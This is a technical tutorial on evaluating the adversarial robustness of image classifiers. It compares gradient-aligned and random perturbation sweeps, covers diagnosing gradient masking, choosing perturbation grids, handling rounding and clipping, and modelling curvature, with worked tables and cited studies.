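Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested how much of an attack's effect remains when its direction is only partly right. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a standard residual network that classified 94.8% of them correctly. For each image, they found an attack direction with projected gradient descent and drew 100 random directions of the same ℓ2 length. They then mixed the attack direction with each random one, using weights of α and 1 − α respectively, and rescaled the mixture to the original length. Raising α from 0 to 1 therefore rotates the perturbation from the random direction to the attack direction.

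For a typical image, the share of the 100 mixtures that kept the correct label dropped from 75% to 25% while α changed by only about 0.11. Yuezhang and Wei report the inverse of this change as a slope, which averaged 8.9. Since a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the attack, a change of 0.11 turns the perturbation by roughly 10 to 13 degrees when the drop occurs in the middle of the range. The classifier also mislabeled a minority of images under many of the purely random perturbations. These images lie close to the decision boundary, and accuracy on them fell more gradually.

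Yuezhang and Wei explain the sharp drop with a simple geometric model. The damaging directions around an image form a cap on a sphere, centred on the attack direction, and a perturbation changes the label once its component along that direction passes a threshold. A flat decision boundary produces exactly such a cap, but it should also produce an even sharper drop. With 3,072 inputs, random directions have cosines of only about ±0.018 with the gradient, so all 100 mixtures would cross a flat boundary at almost the same α. The slope would then be above 30, even if the attack followed the signs of a gradient with normally distributed entries. The observed slope of 8.9 suggests that the distance to the boundary depends more on the random part of the mixture than a flat boundary allows, although widely spaced values of α would also lower the measured slope. Yuezhang and Wei interpret the finite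 slope as a slight departure from a linear boundary.

The cap model also allows two successful searches to return very different perturbations, so a low cosine between their results does not prove that either search failed. If the boundary is a distance r away, up to (ε/r)² mutually perpendicular perturbations of size ε can reach it. For the cat photograph, with r = 0.2, up to 25 perpendicular perturbations of size 1 can reach the boundary, each with a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient.

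### How a gradient becomes uninformative

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that gradient masking can make a search for damaging perturbations fail without reducing their number.

One cause is saturation. Suppose we multiply all the logits for the cat photograph by 100. The margin becomes 180, and the probability of "dog" falls to about 10⁻⁷⁸, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, so a search that follows it doesn't move. The gradient of the margin still points towards the decision boundary, so following that gradient instead fixes the problem in this case.

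A step that has no useful derivative causes the same problem. If a network first rounds each pixel to one of eight levels, the output is constant between jumps, so the computed gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, run the network unchanged but replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step barely changes the image, as with rounding, the approximation can pass the gradient through unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the search often needs more iterations.

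Very long computations, such as a defence that runs a network many times in a loop, can make the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues handle these by rewriting the search in terms of other variables. For networks that use random numbers, they average the gradient over many runs. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference whose designers claimed resistance to attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on one of these effects, and the new methods defeated six completely and one partially. Masking can also arise without any such component, for instance when training on one-step perturbations produces a network whose gradient is a poor guide for a single step.

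### Randomness in diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. Diffusion purification adds noise to an incoming image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to a classifier. The gradient changes from run to run because the added noise does.

Yuezhang and Wei attacked such a system on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. Its accuracy was about 86% without an attack. Projected gradient descent reduced this only to 71.9%, or to 59.3% when the attack averaged the gradient over 15 runs. When they fixed the random numbers, so that the attack and the test used the same sequence, accuracy under attack fell to 23.7%. On ImageNet, where they used the smooth-approximation method, fixing the random numbers reduced accuracy under attack from 63.7% to 29.5%.

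The attacks had been perturbing inputs in the wrong direction. Perturbations computed under two different random sequences had an average cosine of only 0.08. Averaging the gradient raised the cosine with the fixed-sequence attack only to 0.17, because the averaged gradient gives a direction that works against the average of many systems, while the test uses one particular random sequence. Even at the same cosine, real attacks did more damage than mixtures of the fixed-sequence attack and random noise, which suggests that real attacks also exploit curvature.

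Someone attacking a live system would not know its next random numbers, and Athalye and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only their distribution. The 23.7% figure, which comes from a fixed random sequence, therefore overstates what such an attacker could do in one attempt, but it is the better measure of how sensitive the system is to its input.

For both random and gradient-aligned probes, the perturbed and unperturbed runs should use the same random sequence, and the comparison should be repeated over several sequences. With fresh random numbers on each run, the output would change substantially even at a perturbation size of zero. In the purified image, the internal noise caused about 170 times as much variance as small input changes did.

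### Checks and the reasons for them

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking. The first four rows of the table restate them as conditions a sound measurement meets, and one row combines the two signs about perturbation size. The last row is the standard numerical test of a derivative.

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| No random perturbation does more damage than the gradient-aligned one at the same size and in the same norm | To first order, the gradient gives the steepest direction |
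| Repeated search does at least as well as one step | The search can take the same step and then improve on it |
| Attacks without gradients do no better than attacks with them | An attacker who has the gradient is free to ignore it |
| Damage grows with size and eventually reaches every image | A larger limit includes all smaller perturbations, and at an ℓ∞ size of 1 any image can become any other |
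| The gradient matches finite differences | A derivative is the limit of such differences |

#### Random perturbations against the gradient

The random check usually draws 100,000 or more points within the limit and looks for a label change that the gradient search missed. Finding one is strong evidence of a problem with the search, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the search worked. If the cat network were linear and its derivatives followed a bell curve, 100,000 uniform draws would have at least an even chance of finding a label change only if the margin were below about 6% of what the sign perturbation could remove.

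Comparing margins is a much more sensitive check than waiting for the label to change. At small sizes, the ℓ2 gap for a single output should be √d, or 55 for the cat photograph. If the computed direction has a cosine of c with the true gradient, the measured gap is c√d. A gap of 10 would mean a cosine of about 0.18, and 100 random draws are enough to detect a shortfall that large. The comparison fails only where the output is flat, because both responses are then zero.

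#### Finite differences

To compare the gradient with finite differences, choose a unit direction v and a small distance h, and calculate

(F(x + hv) − F(x − hv)) / 2h.

The result should be close to g·v. The gradient's direction is the best first choice for v, because the expected result is then the length of the gradient, which is 9 for the cat photograph. Along a typical random direction, the expected result is only about 0.16, so rounding errors matter more. Rounding errors also dominate if h is too small, while the error from curvature dominates if h is too large.

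This test finds mistakes in the computed derivative, but it can miss masking. In the network that rounds pixels to eight levels, the gradient and a finite difference with a small step h are usually both zero, so they agree. Repeating the calculation with h close to the perturbation sizes of interest reveals the jumps.

#### A worked set of checks

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the following accuracies for its own defence. The attacks use an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 unless the table lists a different one.

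| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One gradient step | 76.81% |
| 40 steps | 44.83% |
| 40 steps, computed on a different network | 70.13% |
| 40 steps at 16/255 | 26.59% |
| 40 steps at 32/255 | 14.66% |
| 40 steps at 64/255 | 8.12% |
| 40 steps at 255/255 | 0% |

For each image that survived the 40-step search, 100,000 random points produced no errors. The defence meets all of Athalye and colleagues' conditions, but its 8% accuracy at 64/255, where every value can change by a quarter of the brightness range, is high enough to justify a longer search at that size.

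*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds the condition that accuracy should not drop far when a repeated search replaces a reasonable single step. This defence appears to fail that condition, since its accuracy drops by 32 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if the single step has the full length ε, because one small step from a 40-step search hardly moves the image. Ordinary curvature can also cause a large drop, so the drop is a good reason to distrust the one-step curve but weaker evidence of masking.

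*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, combines three signals to check for gradient masking before running a full evaluation. One signal is the difference between attacks with and without access to the gradient. The three signals together detected masking more often than any one alone.

### Testing the search on a planted error

The conditions above check for symptoms of a failed search. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test the search on a problem with a known answer. They keep every layer of the network except the last. They draw random points around one image, some well inside the allowed distance and others exactly at its edge. They train a new last layer to give the image and the inner points one label and the edge points another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly,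 each edge point is a damaging perturbation within the limit, so a good search should find an error. Otherwise, they skip the image.

The test also rescales the new layer's outputs to the original range of logits, because some weak attacks fail when logits are very large or very small. As a control, it runs a random search with about as many samples as the attack uses. If the random search also succeeds often, the planted error was too easy to find.

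Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the attacks that the designers of 13 published defences had used in their evaluations. Eleven of these evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of the eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks that passed the test. An attack that fails is too weak to support a claim of robustness, though the network may still be robust. Passing shows only that the attack can find errors of the planted kind.

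### Why passing the checks is not proof

A search can pass the checks and still miss damaging perturbations. In the worked example, the defence had 44.83% accuracy at 8/255 under the 40-step search, but AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, reduced this to 39.43%. At least about one in eight of the images that survived the 40-step search therefore had a damaging perturbation within the limit, and testing 100,000 random points per image had found none of them.

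Athalye and colleagues warn that their signs of masking may not cover every case. Carlini and colleagues add that existing attacks and their default settings were developed against existing defences, so they may work poorly on a new one. They recommend asking why the search might fail on a particular network, then designing an attack to overcome that problem.

A search that progresses smoothly is not proof either. Durgule recorded the path of each search on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. Networks trained on perturbed images had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients, although their accuracy under attack differed substantially. The networks differed more clearly in how many steps it took to change the label, but that number also depends on the step size and attack strength.

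The worst case is hard to establish because it covers every allowed perturbation, and Carlini and colleagues note that computing it exactly is usually intractable. The solver that Tjeng and colleagues used can establish it for small networks. For larger networks, a search yields only the largest response found so far, which means little unless the report also gives the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts.

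## Choosing the perturbation sizes and running the sweep

A sweep repeats the measurement over a grid of perturbation sizes, on the same images and in the same norm, because a result at one size does not show how the network behaves at others. The grid has to cover the very different sizes at which random and gradient-aligned perturbations take effect.

### Why one size is not enough

Benchmarks usually rank networks by robust accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under attack, at one standard perturbation size. For CIFAR-10 this is 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 networks at ten sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 moved at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, all ten networks tested moved at least two places under ℓ∞.

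The networks' ranks change with perturbation size because their accuracy curves cross. At an ℓ2 size of 0.5, one network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations keeps 71.1% accuracy, while another trained against three norms keeps 58.9%. At larger sizes, the second network is more accurate. Some rank changes matter less because several networks have almost the same accuracy. At size 0.5, five networks are within 1.6 percentage points of each other, so a small change in accuracy can move a network by four places.

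Scionis and colleagues draw the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size from one search per image, using attacks that look for the shortest perturbation that causes an error. The curve's height at size ε is the share of images whose shortest such perturbation is longer than ε. Images that the network already misclassifies have a shortest perturbation of length zero, so the curve starts at the ordinary accuracy.

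No single attack finds the shortest perturbation for every image, so Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks and keep the shortest result for each image. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. It can still lie above the true curve, since an attack outside the pool might find a shorter perturbation. The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, so it can fail under gradient masking.

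They then rank networks by the area under the curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical network that does as well on each image as the best network in the pool. The area under each curve equals the average distance, so the score is a ratio of average distances. This ranking can be very different from the ranking at a single perturbation size. One network trained against ℓ1 perturbations is 14th of 20 at an ℓ2 size of 0.5 but third by area.

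Using the area under the curve avoids choosing a single size, but it weights all sizes equally, and images far from the boundary contribute most to it. Scionis and colleagues note that the area does not show whether a network is more robust at small sizes or at large ones. The left end of the curve is more useful for studying barely visible changes.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing robustness measures at a single perturbation size with curves across sizes. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argued that single-size measures miss properties needed for a reliable comparison. The best perturbation size for training also depends on the size of the attack. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022), training at size 4 gives the highest accuracy, 82.7%,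 under attacks of size 2. Under attacks of size 8, it gives 41.2%, compared with 55.8% for training at size 10.

Testing random noise at only one size can be just as misleading. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests an adversarial-example detector that falsely flags 5% of clean images. With random noise of 4/255 or 8/255, the false alarm rate is slightly below 5%, but at 32/255 it rises to 17.5%.

### Laying out the grid

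For the cat photograph, a gradient-aligned probe should change the label at an ℓ2 size of about 0.2, while a random probe typically needs about 11. The table shows the linear predictions for sizes between 0.002 and 20.

| ℓ2 size | Average change per value, in brightness steps | Fall in margin, gradient-aligned | Typical change in margin, random | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0 |
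| 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | beyond the boundary | 0.3 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 20 | 92 | beyond the boundary | 3.2 | 29% |

This grid covers four powers of ten with five steps per power, so it has 21 sizes, each 1.58 times the one before. A linear grid of 21 sizes from 0 to 20 would miss the whole range in which the gradient-aligned probe takes effect, because its first nonzero size would be 1, five times the distance to the boundary.

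The smallest perturbation sizes should lie in the linear range, where the measured gap can be compared with √d. The grid starts low enough if the response divided by the perturbation size is nearly the same at the three smallest sizes.

The upper end of the sweep should be well above the size at which random perturbations start to change labels. For example, in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) report that uniform noise of up to 0.03 per value, an ℓ2 length of about 1, lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 93.6% to 92.6%. Noise of up to 0.1, a length of about 3.2, lowered it to 70.7%.

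A short pilot run on 50 or 100 images is the easiest way to find both ends of the grid. Scionis and colleagues took nine of their ten sizes from percentiles of the distances their attacks found, which places the sizes where the curve falls. For a comparison with random noise, the grid has to extend about √d times as far. All the networks being compared should share one grid, because otherwise the results have to be interpolated.

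Bisection is an alternative when only one point on the random curve matters. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, look for the largest noise level up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep their label. They start with one level that is low enough and one that is too high, then repeatedly test a level between them. On a logarithmic scale, eight halvings reduce a range of four powers of ten to within 4%. For attacked digits on their smallest convolutional networks, the average result was a standard deviation of 0.027. A linear grid of 100 levels up to 1.6, which they used for a different network, would have only one level below this value. Bisection doesn't produce a curve, and it can miss a label that changes and then changes back.

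### Converting between norms and units

The table converts some common sizes for an image of 3,072 values.

| Perturbation | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by half a brightness step | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| Every value moves by 8 steps | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| Each value moves by a random amount of up to 8 steps | 0.031 | about 1.0 |
| One value moves by 8 steps | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Every value moves by 2.3 steps | 0.009 | 0.5 |

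For CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. That is 3.5 times the standard ℓ2 size for CIFAR-10, so the two standard tests are not equally severe. The maximum ℓ2 length grows with the number of inputs, reaching 12.2 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Preprocessing can also cause confusion about the perturbation's size. Many networks first subtract each colour channel's average and divide by its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.1 after this step is a change of 0.025 in the original brightness. It is safest to add the perturbation to brightness values between 0 and 1 and treat the preprocessing as the network's first layer, so that the gradient accounts for it.

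### Rounding and number formats

An image file with 8 bits per value can store only 256 brightness levels. If every value of such an image moves by less than half a step, rounding restores the original exactly. For an image with 3,072 values, rounding therefore removes any evenly spread change shorter than about 0.11, which includes the nine smallest sizes in the grid above. A change of the same length concentrated on a few values can remain after rounding, because it can move those values by more than half a step.

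Rounding also distorts random noise. At a length of 0.11, about a third of the values in a Gaussian perturbation are larger than half a step in magnitude. Rounding turns most of these into full steps and removes the smaller values, which increases the total length to about 0.12. At a length of 0.02, rounding usually removes the entire perturbation.

The sweep should therefore give the network unrounded values, unless the question is about image files. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) analysed 35 attack methods and found that almost all of them produce unrounded images, some of which the network classifies correctly again after rounding. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) notes that the shortest perturbations are now so small that rounding changes them considerably. For a claim about files, one should round each perturbed image and remeasure its distance from the original before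 running the network.

Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can cause the same loss. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about one brightness step apart, so small perturbations of bright pixels are rounded away on entering the network. Logits between 4 and 8 change in steps of 0.03, about 100 times the typical random response at the lowest size in the grid. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic these steps are about 0.0000005, although errors build up from layer to layer.

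To estimate the numerical error, one can run the same unperturbed image in two different batches and compare the margins. A response to a random perturbation is unreliable if it is less than about ten times that difference. If some perturbation sizes in the grid produce responses this small, 64-bit arithmetic reduces the numerical error.

A network that will run at low precision needs a separate sweep at that precision. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports that rounding a network's internal values removes the effect of small perturbations but amplifies larger ones. A network with 5-bit internal values had nearly the same accuracy as the original on clean images but was much easier to attack.

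### Clipping to valid pixel values

Clipping shortens a perturbation most at the large sizes where random noise changes labels. Suppose an image's brightness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise of length 11 has a length of about 9.8 after clipping. The noise must start with a length of about 30 to have a length of 20 after clipping. The clipped length cannot exceed about 32 in such an image, however large the noise, because at that length every value has reached 0 or 1.

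Plotting the results against the intended size would therefore make the network look more robust to noise than it is. One solution is to plot them against the length after clipping. Another is to scale up the perturbation by a factor that gives it the intended length after clipping. People used to search for this factor by trial and error, but Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to calculate it exactly for any ℓp norm. This is possible because the change in each input value grows in proportion to the factor until it reaches its limit, then stays fixed.

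Rescaling restores the perturbation's length but not its direction. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) describes both effects for a different kind of clipping, which limits each value's change to ±ε and turns the perturbation away from the gradient. Clipping to valid brightness also makes random noise lower the contrast on average, because dark pixels have little room to get darker and bright pixels have little room to get brighter. If the network is sensitive to contrast, part of its response at large sizes comes from this loss of contrast. Rerunning the largest few sizes without clipping shows how much difference clipping makes.

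### Absolute sizes and sizes scaled by distance

The same absolute size can leave one image's label unchanged and push another image far past the boundary, so averaging over images blurs the curve. The alternative is to divide the size by each image's estimated distance to the boundary. If the network is linear near every image, all the gradient-aligned curves then reach the boundary at 1. For two classes, the random flip rate at a given scaled size is also the same for every image. Differences between the scaled curves show where the linear prediction fails.

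However, scaled sizes hide the distance to the boundary, so a network whose boundaries are ten times further away could have the same scaled curves. The scaling is also unstable for images that are very close to the boundary or have a gradient of almost zero. Scaled sizes are better for studying the shape of the response, but absolute sizes are better for comparing networks or studying noise of a known strength.

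One sweep is enough for both plots, because dividing an image's perturbation sizes by its distance only moves its curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. The grid of sizes has to be wide enough for both the nearest and furthest images. If the estimated distances run from 0.05 to 1, a random probe would typically need a length of 55 to change the furthest image's label, which is more than the valid pixel range allows. For such images, the sweep can show only that random noise rarely changes the label at any possible size.

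### Which inputs to include

The images should be a random sample of the kind of data the network will see, excluding its training set, where gradients can be unusually small. The experimenter should fix the list before anyone looks at the results.

Many studies keep only the images that the network classifies correctly. This is reasonable for studying attacks, but it leaves out images close to the boundary and gives a different set of images for each network. A fair comparison can use the images that all the networks classify correctly, or use every image and report the misclassified ones separately.

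The choice of images can change the reported detection rate. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) used random noise to detect attacks on medical images in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. On one set of chest X-rays, their method detected 86.1% of the attacks when they used all 624 images, and 98.0% when they kept only the 429 that the network had classified correctly with high confidence.

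#### Attacked images

Attacked images need a separate sweep because they respond to noise differently. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image just past the boundary. If an attack moves the cat photograph 0.01 past a flat boundary, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value restores the original label in 16% of draws. The same noise would almost never change the label of the original photograph, which is 0.2 from the boundary.

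This cannot be the whole explanation. With a flat boundary, noise restores the original label in at most half of the draws, but Dziedzic and Krishnan found that small random perturbations raised the network's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 0% to about 85%. The region with the wrong label must therefore curve or narrow around many of these images. This is consistent with their measurements of the second derivatives of the network's output, which show how fast the gradient changes. The largest values were on average about ten times as high at attacked images as at the originals.

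As Dziedzic and Krishnan added more noise to an attacked image, its label changed from the wrong class back to the original and then to an unrelated class. Longer attacks narrowed the range of noise levels that restored the original label, until no level did. An attacker can therefore keep noise from restoring the label by moving the image further from the original.

Bell and colleagues later tested the difference on more networks. With a large convolutional network on MNIST, ordinary digits withstood about nine times as much noise as attacked ones. On ImageNet, ordinary images withstood 13 times as much noise as attacked ones with VGG-16 and three times as much with AlexNet, though all of those images came from one class, goldfinches. The simplest MNIST networks gave the opposite result, and with one of them attacked digits withstood about six times as much noise as ordinary ones. Bell and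 colleagues attribute this to the long attacks these networks required, which moved the images deep inside the wrong class.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also found that the useful noise level varied. Their method compares the network's output before and after adding noise, and takes the median of eight repeats. On average it detected 94.8% of successful attacks, with false alarms on 3.0% of clean images. The best standard deviation for the noise was between 0.02 and 0.05 for most attacks, depending on the network and the images, but 0.01 for DeepFool, whose perturbations are smaller. *PASA* (2024) warns that enough noise can change the output for ordinary images more than for attacked ones. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska suggest that attackers would find it hard to adapt to their method, but they did not test this. Dziedzic and Krishnan's results give reason to doubt it, because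 an attack that allowed for one kind of noise reduced accuracy under a different kind to 24%.

### Perturbing text

Text has no direct equivalent of a small change in brightness. A language model first turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both probes can perturb these numbers instead. A text of 20 tokens with 768 numbers each has an input dimension of 15,360, so for a single output the gap at small sizes should be about 124.

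Sweeping the size of perturbations to token embeddings measures how sensitive the rest of the network is to those embeddings. It does not show how the network responds to different wording, because a slightly changed embedding usually belongs to no token. If the change is shorter than half the distance to the nearest other token's embedding, the original token is still the closest. Replacing a word moves the input to another embedding, which may be far outside the range where the network is approximately linear, and adding or removing a word changes the number of inputs. Embeddings also have different scales in different models, so the perturbation size should be divided by a typical distance between token embeddings before comparing models.

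Testing sensitivity to wording requires real edits to the text. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes random noise for text as replacing words with synonyms, or masking words and letting a language model fill them in, and notes that this is easy for characters and words but difficult for whole sentences. The perturbation size is then the number of edits. A gradient-aligned version estimates the effect of each possible replacement by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings, then tries the replacements with the largest predicted effect. These estimates can be inaccurate because each replacement changes the embedding by a large amount, so the model has to be run on each edited text to find the real effect.

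### The procedure

These steps use ℓ2 and a ten-class image network. For ℓ∞, use the sign versions of both probes.

1. Fix the images, the norm and the range of pixel values. Save the list of images and note which ones each network classifies correctly.
2. Switch the network to evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, which randomly disables units during training. It also makes batch normalisation use stored averages, so that an image's output does not depend on the other images in the batch. Turn off random cropping and similar changes to the images too.
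3. Run each unperturbed image twice, in different batches. Store the logits and use the difference between the two runs as the numerical error.
4. Compute the gradients of all ten logits. Use them to estimate the distance to each rival class, and choose the rival j with the nearest boundary. The output to follow is z_k − z_j, where k is the predicted class. Check the gradient against finite differences.
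5. Run a pilot on 50 images, set the grid, and keep it the same for every network.
6. For each image, draw 50 random directions from a seed based on the image's number, and use each direction with both signs. This gives 100 perturbations. Reuse them at every size and for every network.
7. At each size, scale both probes to the same length, clip them if the images have to be valid, and rescale them. Record the length achieved.
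8. Run the network on every perturbed image. Store z_k − z_j, the overall margin and the label.
9. For each image and size, calculate the gradient-aligned response, the root-mean-square random response and the flip rate. Then report the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles over images.
10. Repeat the random part with a second seed. The difference between the two curves gives an idea of the sampling error.

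Using both signs of each perturbation reveals curvature but makes the estimate of the typical response slightly less precise. In the linear range, the two responses are equal and opposite, so 100 perturbations give only 50 independent measurements. This raises the standard error of the typical response for one image from 7% to 10%.

Reusing the same directions at every size makes the curves smoother and easier to compare. It also makes the errors at neighbouring sizes correlated, so a curve can be smooth even when its estimates are imprecise. The second seed in step 10 is a better check of precision.

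### What a sweep costs

A forward pass runs the network once, and a backward pass computes one gradient. The table lists the number of each per image, for 21 perturbation sizes and one random seed.

| Part of the sweep | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed image, twice | 2 | 0 |
| Gradients of ten logits | 0 | 10 |
| Gradient-aligned probe | 21 | 0 |
| 100 random perturbations | 2,100 | 0 |
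| Total | 2,123 | 10 |

The gradient computation reuses one of the forward passes on each unperturbed image. For 1,000 images, the sweep takes about 2.1 million forward passes and 10,000 backward passes, plus the pilot and a few checks. The second seed adds another 2.1 million forward passes.

The random probe accounts for 99% of the forward passes. In the linear range, its response is proportional to perturbation size, so running it at every second size there saves time. That time is better used for extra perturbations at the sizes where labels start to change.

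Adding a repeated gradient search at every size, with 20 steps and three restarts, takes about 1,320 more forward passes and 1,260 more backward passes per image, or about 2,600 in total if both kinds are counted together, as Scionis and colleagues do. Their sets of attacks use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image and give a curve over all sizes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 for a single size. Scionis and colleagues suggest starting with 4,000 passes and rejecting a new network if its curve is already below an established network's curve computed with 12,000, since further searching can only lower the new curve. This is a sound way to save time, although a longer search could also lower the established network's curve.

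## Reading the curves

A sweep gives two curves for each image, one for the gradient-aligned probe and one for random perturbations. A second-order model, which adds curvature to the linear prediction, explains most of their shapes. It also helps separate the network's effects from measurement errors.

### The second-order model

Let F be the margin, g its gradient at the image, and H its Hessian, the d by d matrix of second partial derivatives. For a small perturbation δ,

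F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The last term describes how the slope changes along the perturbation. This is the curvature of the margin as a function of the input, whereas the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues is about the shape of the decision boundary.

Let v be the unit vector opposite to the gradient, the direction in which the margin falls fastest. Along it,

fall in margin ≈ ε‖g‖₂ + ½aε², where a = −vᵀHv.

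The curvature a is positive if the margin falls faster as the perturbation grows. Setting the fall equal to the starting margin m gives the size at which the label changes:

ε = (‖g‖₂/a) (√(1 + 2am/‖g‖₂²) − 1).

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, prove a closely related result for the loss, and the algebra is the same for the margin. If a is the largest curvature in any direction, the formula gives a lower bound on the length of the shortest label-changing perturbation under the second-order model. The bound is exact if the gradient points along the direction of largest curvature. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine between these two directions averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

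For a random perturbation δ = εu, the linear term averages zero because u and −u are equally likely. The curvature term has the same value for both, so it does not cancel. The products of different entries of u average zero and each squared entry averages 1/d, so uᵀHu averages the sum of the diagonal entries of H, called its trace, divided by d. The average fall in margin is therefore

½bε², where b = −trace(H)/d.

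This b is the average curvature over all directions. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) derives the same term for Gaussian noise added to a network's weights, which raises the expected loss by half the noise variance times the trace.

The average curvature is usually much smaller than the curvature along the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss Hessian for each of 100 test images and found that only a few were large. These eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A single eigenvalue of 8 adds only 8/3,072, or about 0.003, to the average. Positive and negative eigenvalues also cancel when averaged.

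#### Slopes of one and two

Both responses are the sum of a linear term, proportional to the perturbation size ε, and a curvature term, proportional to ε². On logarithmic axes, the linear term is a line of slope one and the curvature term is a line of slope two, because doubling ε doubles the first and quadruples the second. Each curve starts with a slope of one and steepens toward two if the curvature term becomes dominant. If the curvature opposes the linear term, the gradient-aligned curve flattens instead. Logarithmic axes cannot show negative values, so the plot should use the root-mean-square random response, with the signed average kept separately.

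The gradient-aligned curve bends once aε/(2‖g‖₂) is no longer small. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) bounds the output change with the same ratio of curvature to gradient length, using the largest curvature. Rescaling the logits doesn't change this ratio, which makes it better than curvature alone for comparing networks.

#### Measuring the curvature

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the Hessian of its logits is zero almost everywhere. Its curvature over a longer distance comes from the changes in slope where the linear pieces meet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore estimate curvature from the difference between the gradients at two points a finite distance apart. This distance should be close to the perturbation sizes of interest.

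The average curvature can come from the sweep itself, because the starting margin minus the average margin over pairs of opposite perturbations estimates ½bε².

*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) describes another way to estimate the trace, by averaging vᵀHv over vectors whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. These vectors have length √d, so dividing the result by d gives the average for unit directions. The paper's experiments use a curvature score based on squared changes in the gradient, so upward and downward bends add up instead of cancelling. This score cannot replace b in the formula for the average random response.

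### A worked sweep

Suppose a two-class network classifies a 32 by 32 colour photograph of a ship with a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 8. The curvature along the gradient is a = 8, in the direction that reduces the margin, and the average curvature is b = 0.02.

Without curvature, the gradient-aligned probe changes the label at size ε = 4/8 = 0.5. A random probe of that size typically moves the margin by 0.5 × 8/√3,072 = 0.07, which is under 2% of its starting value. With curvature, the gradient-aligned probe changes the label when 8ε + 4ε² = 4, which gives ε = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

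The table gives both predictions over a range of perturbation sizes. The random linear term is a root-mean-square value, and the random curvature term is an average. The flip rates are based on the assumption that the curvature term is nearly the same for every draw.

| ℓ2 size | Gradient-aligned fall, no curvature | Gradient-aligned fall, curvature 8 | Random, linear term | Random, curvature term | Flip rate, no curvature | Flip rate, average curvature 0.02 |
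|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.0804 | 0.0014 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | beyond the boundary | beyond the boundary | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 | beyond the boundary | beyond the boundary | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.3% | 1.9% |
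| 14.4 | beyond the boundary | beyond the boundary | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.7% | 18% |
| 20 | beyond the boundary | beyond the boundary | 2.9 | 4.0 | 8% | 50% |
| 30 | beyond the boundary | beyond the boundary | 4.3 | 9.0 | 18% | 88% |

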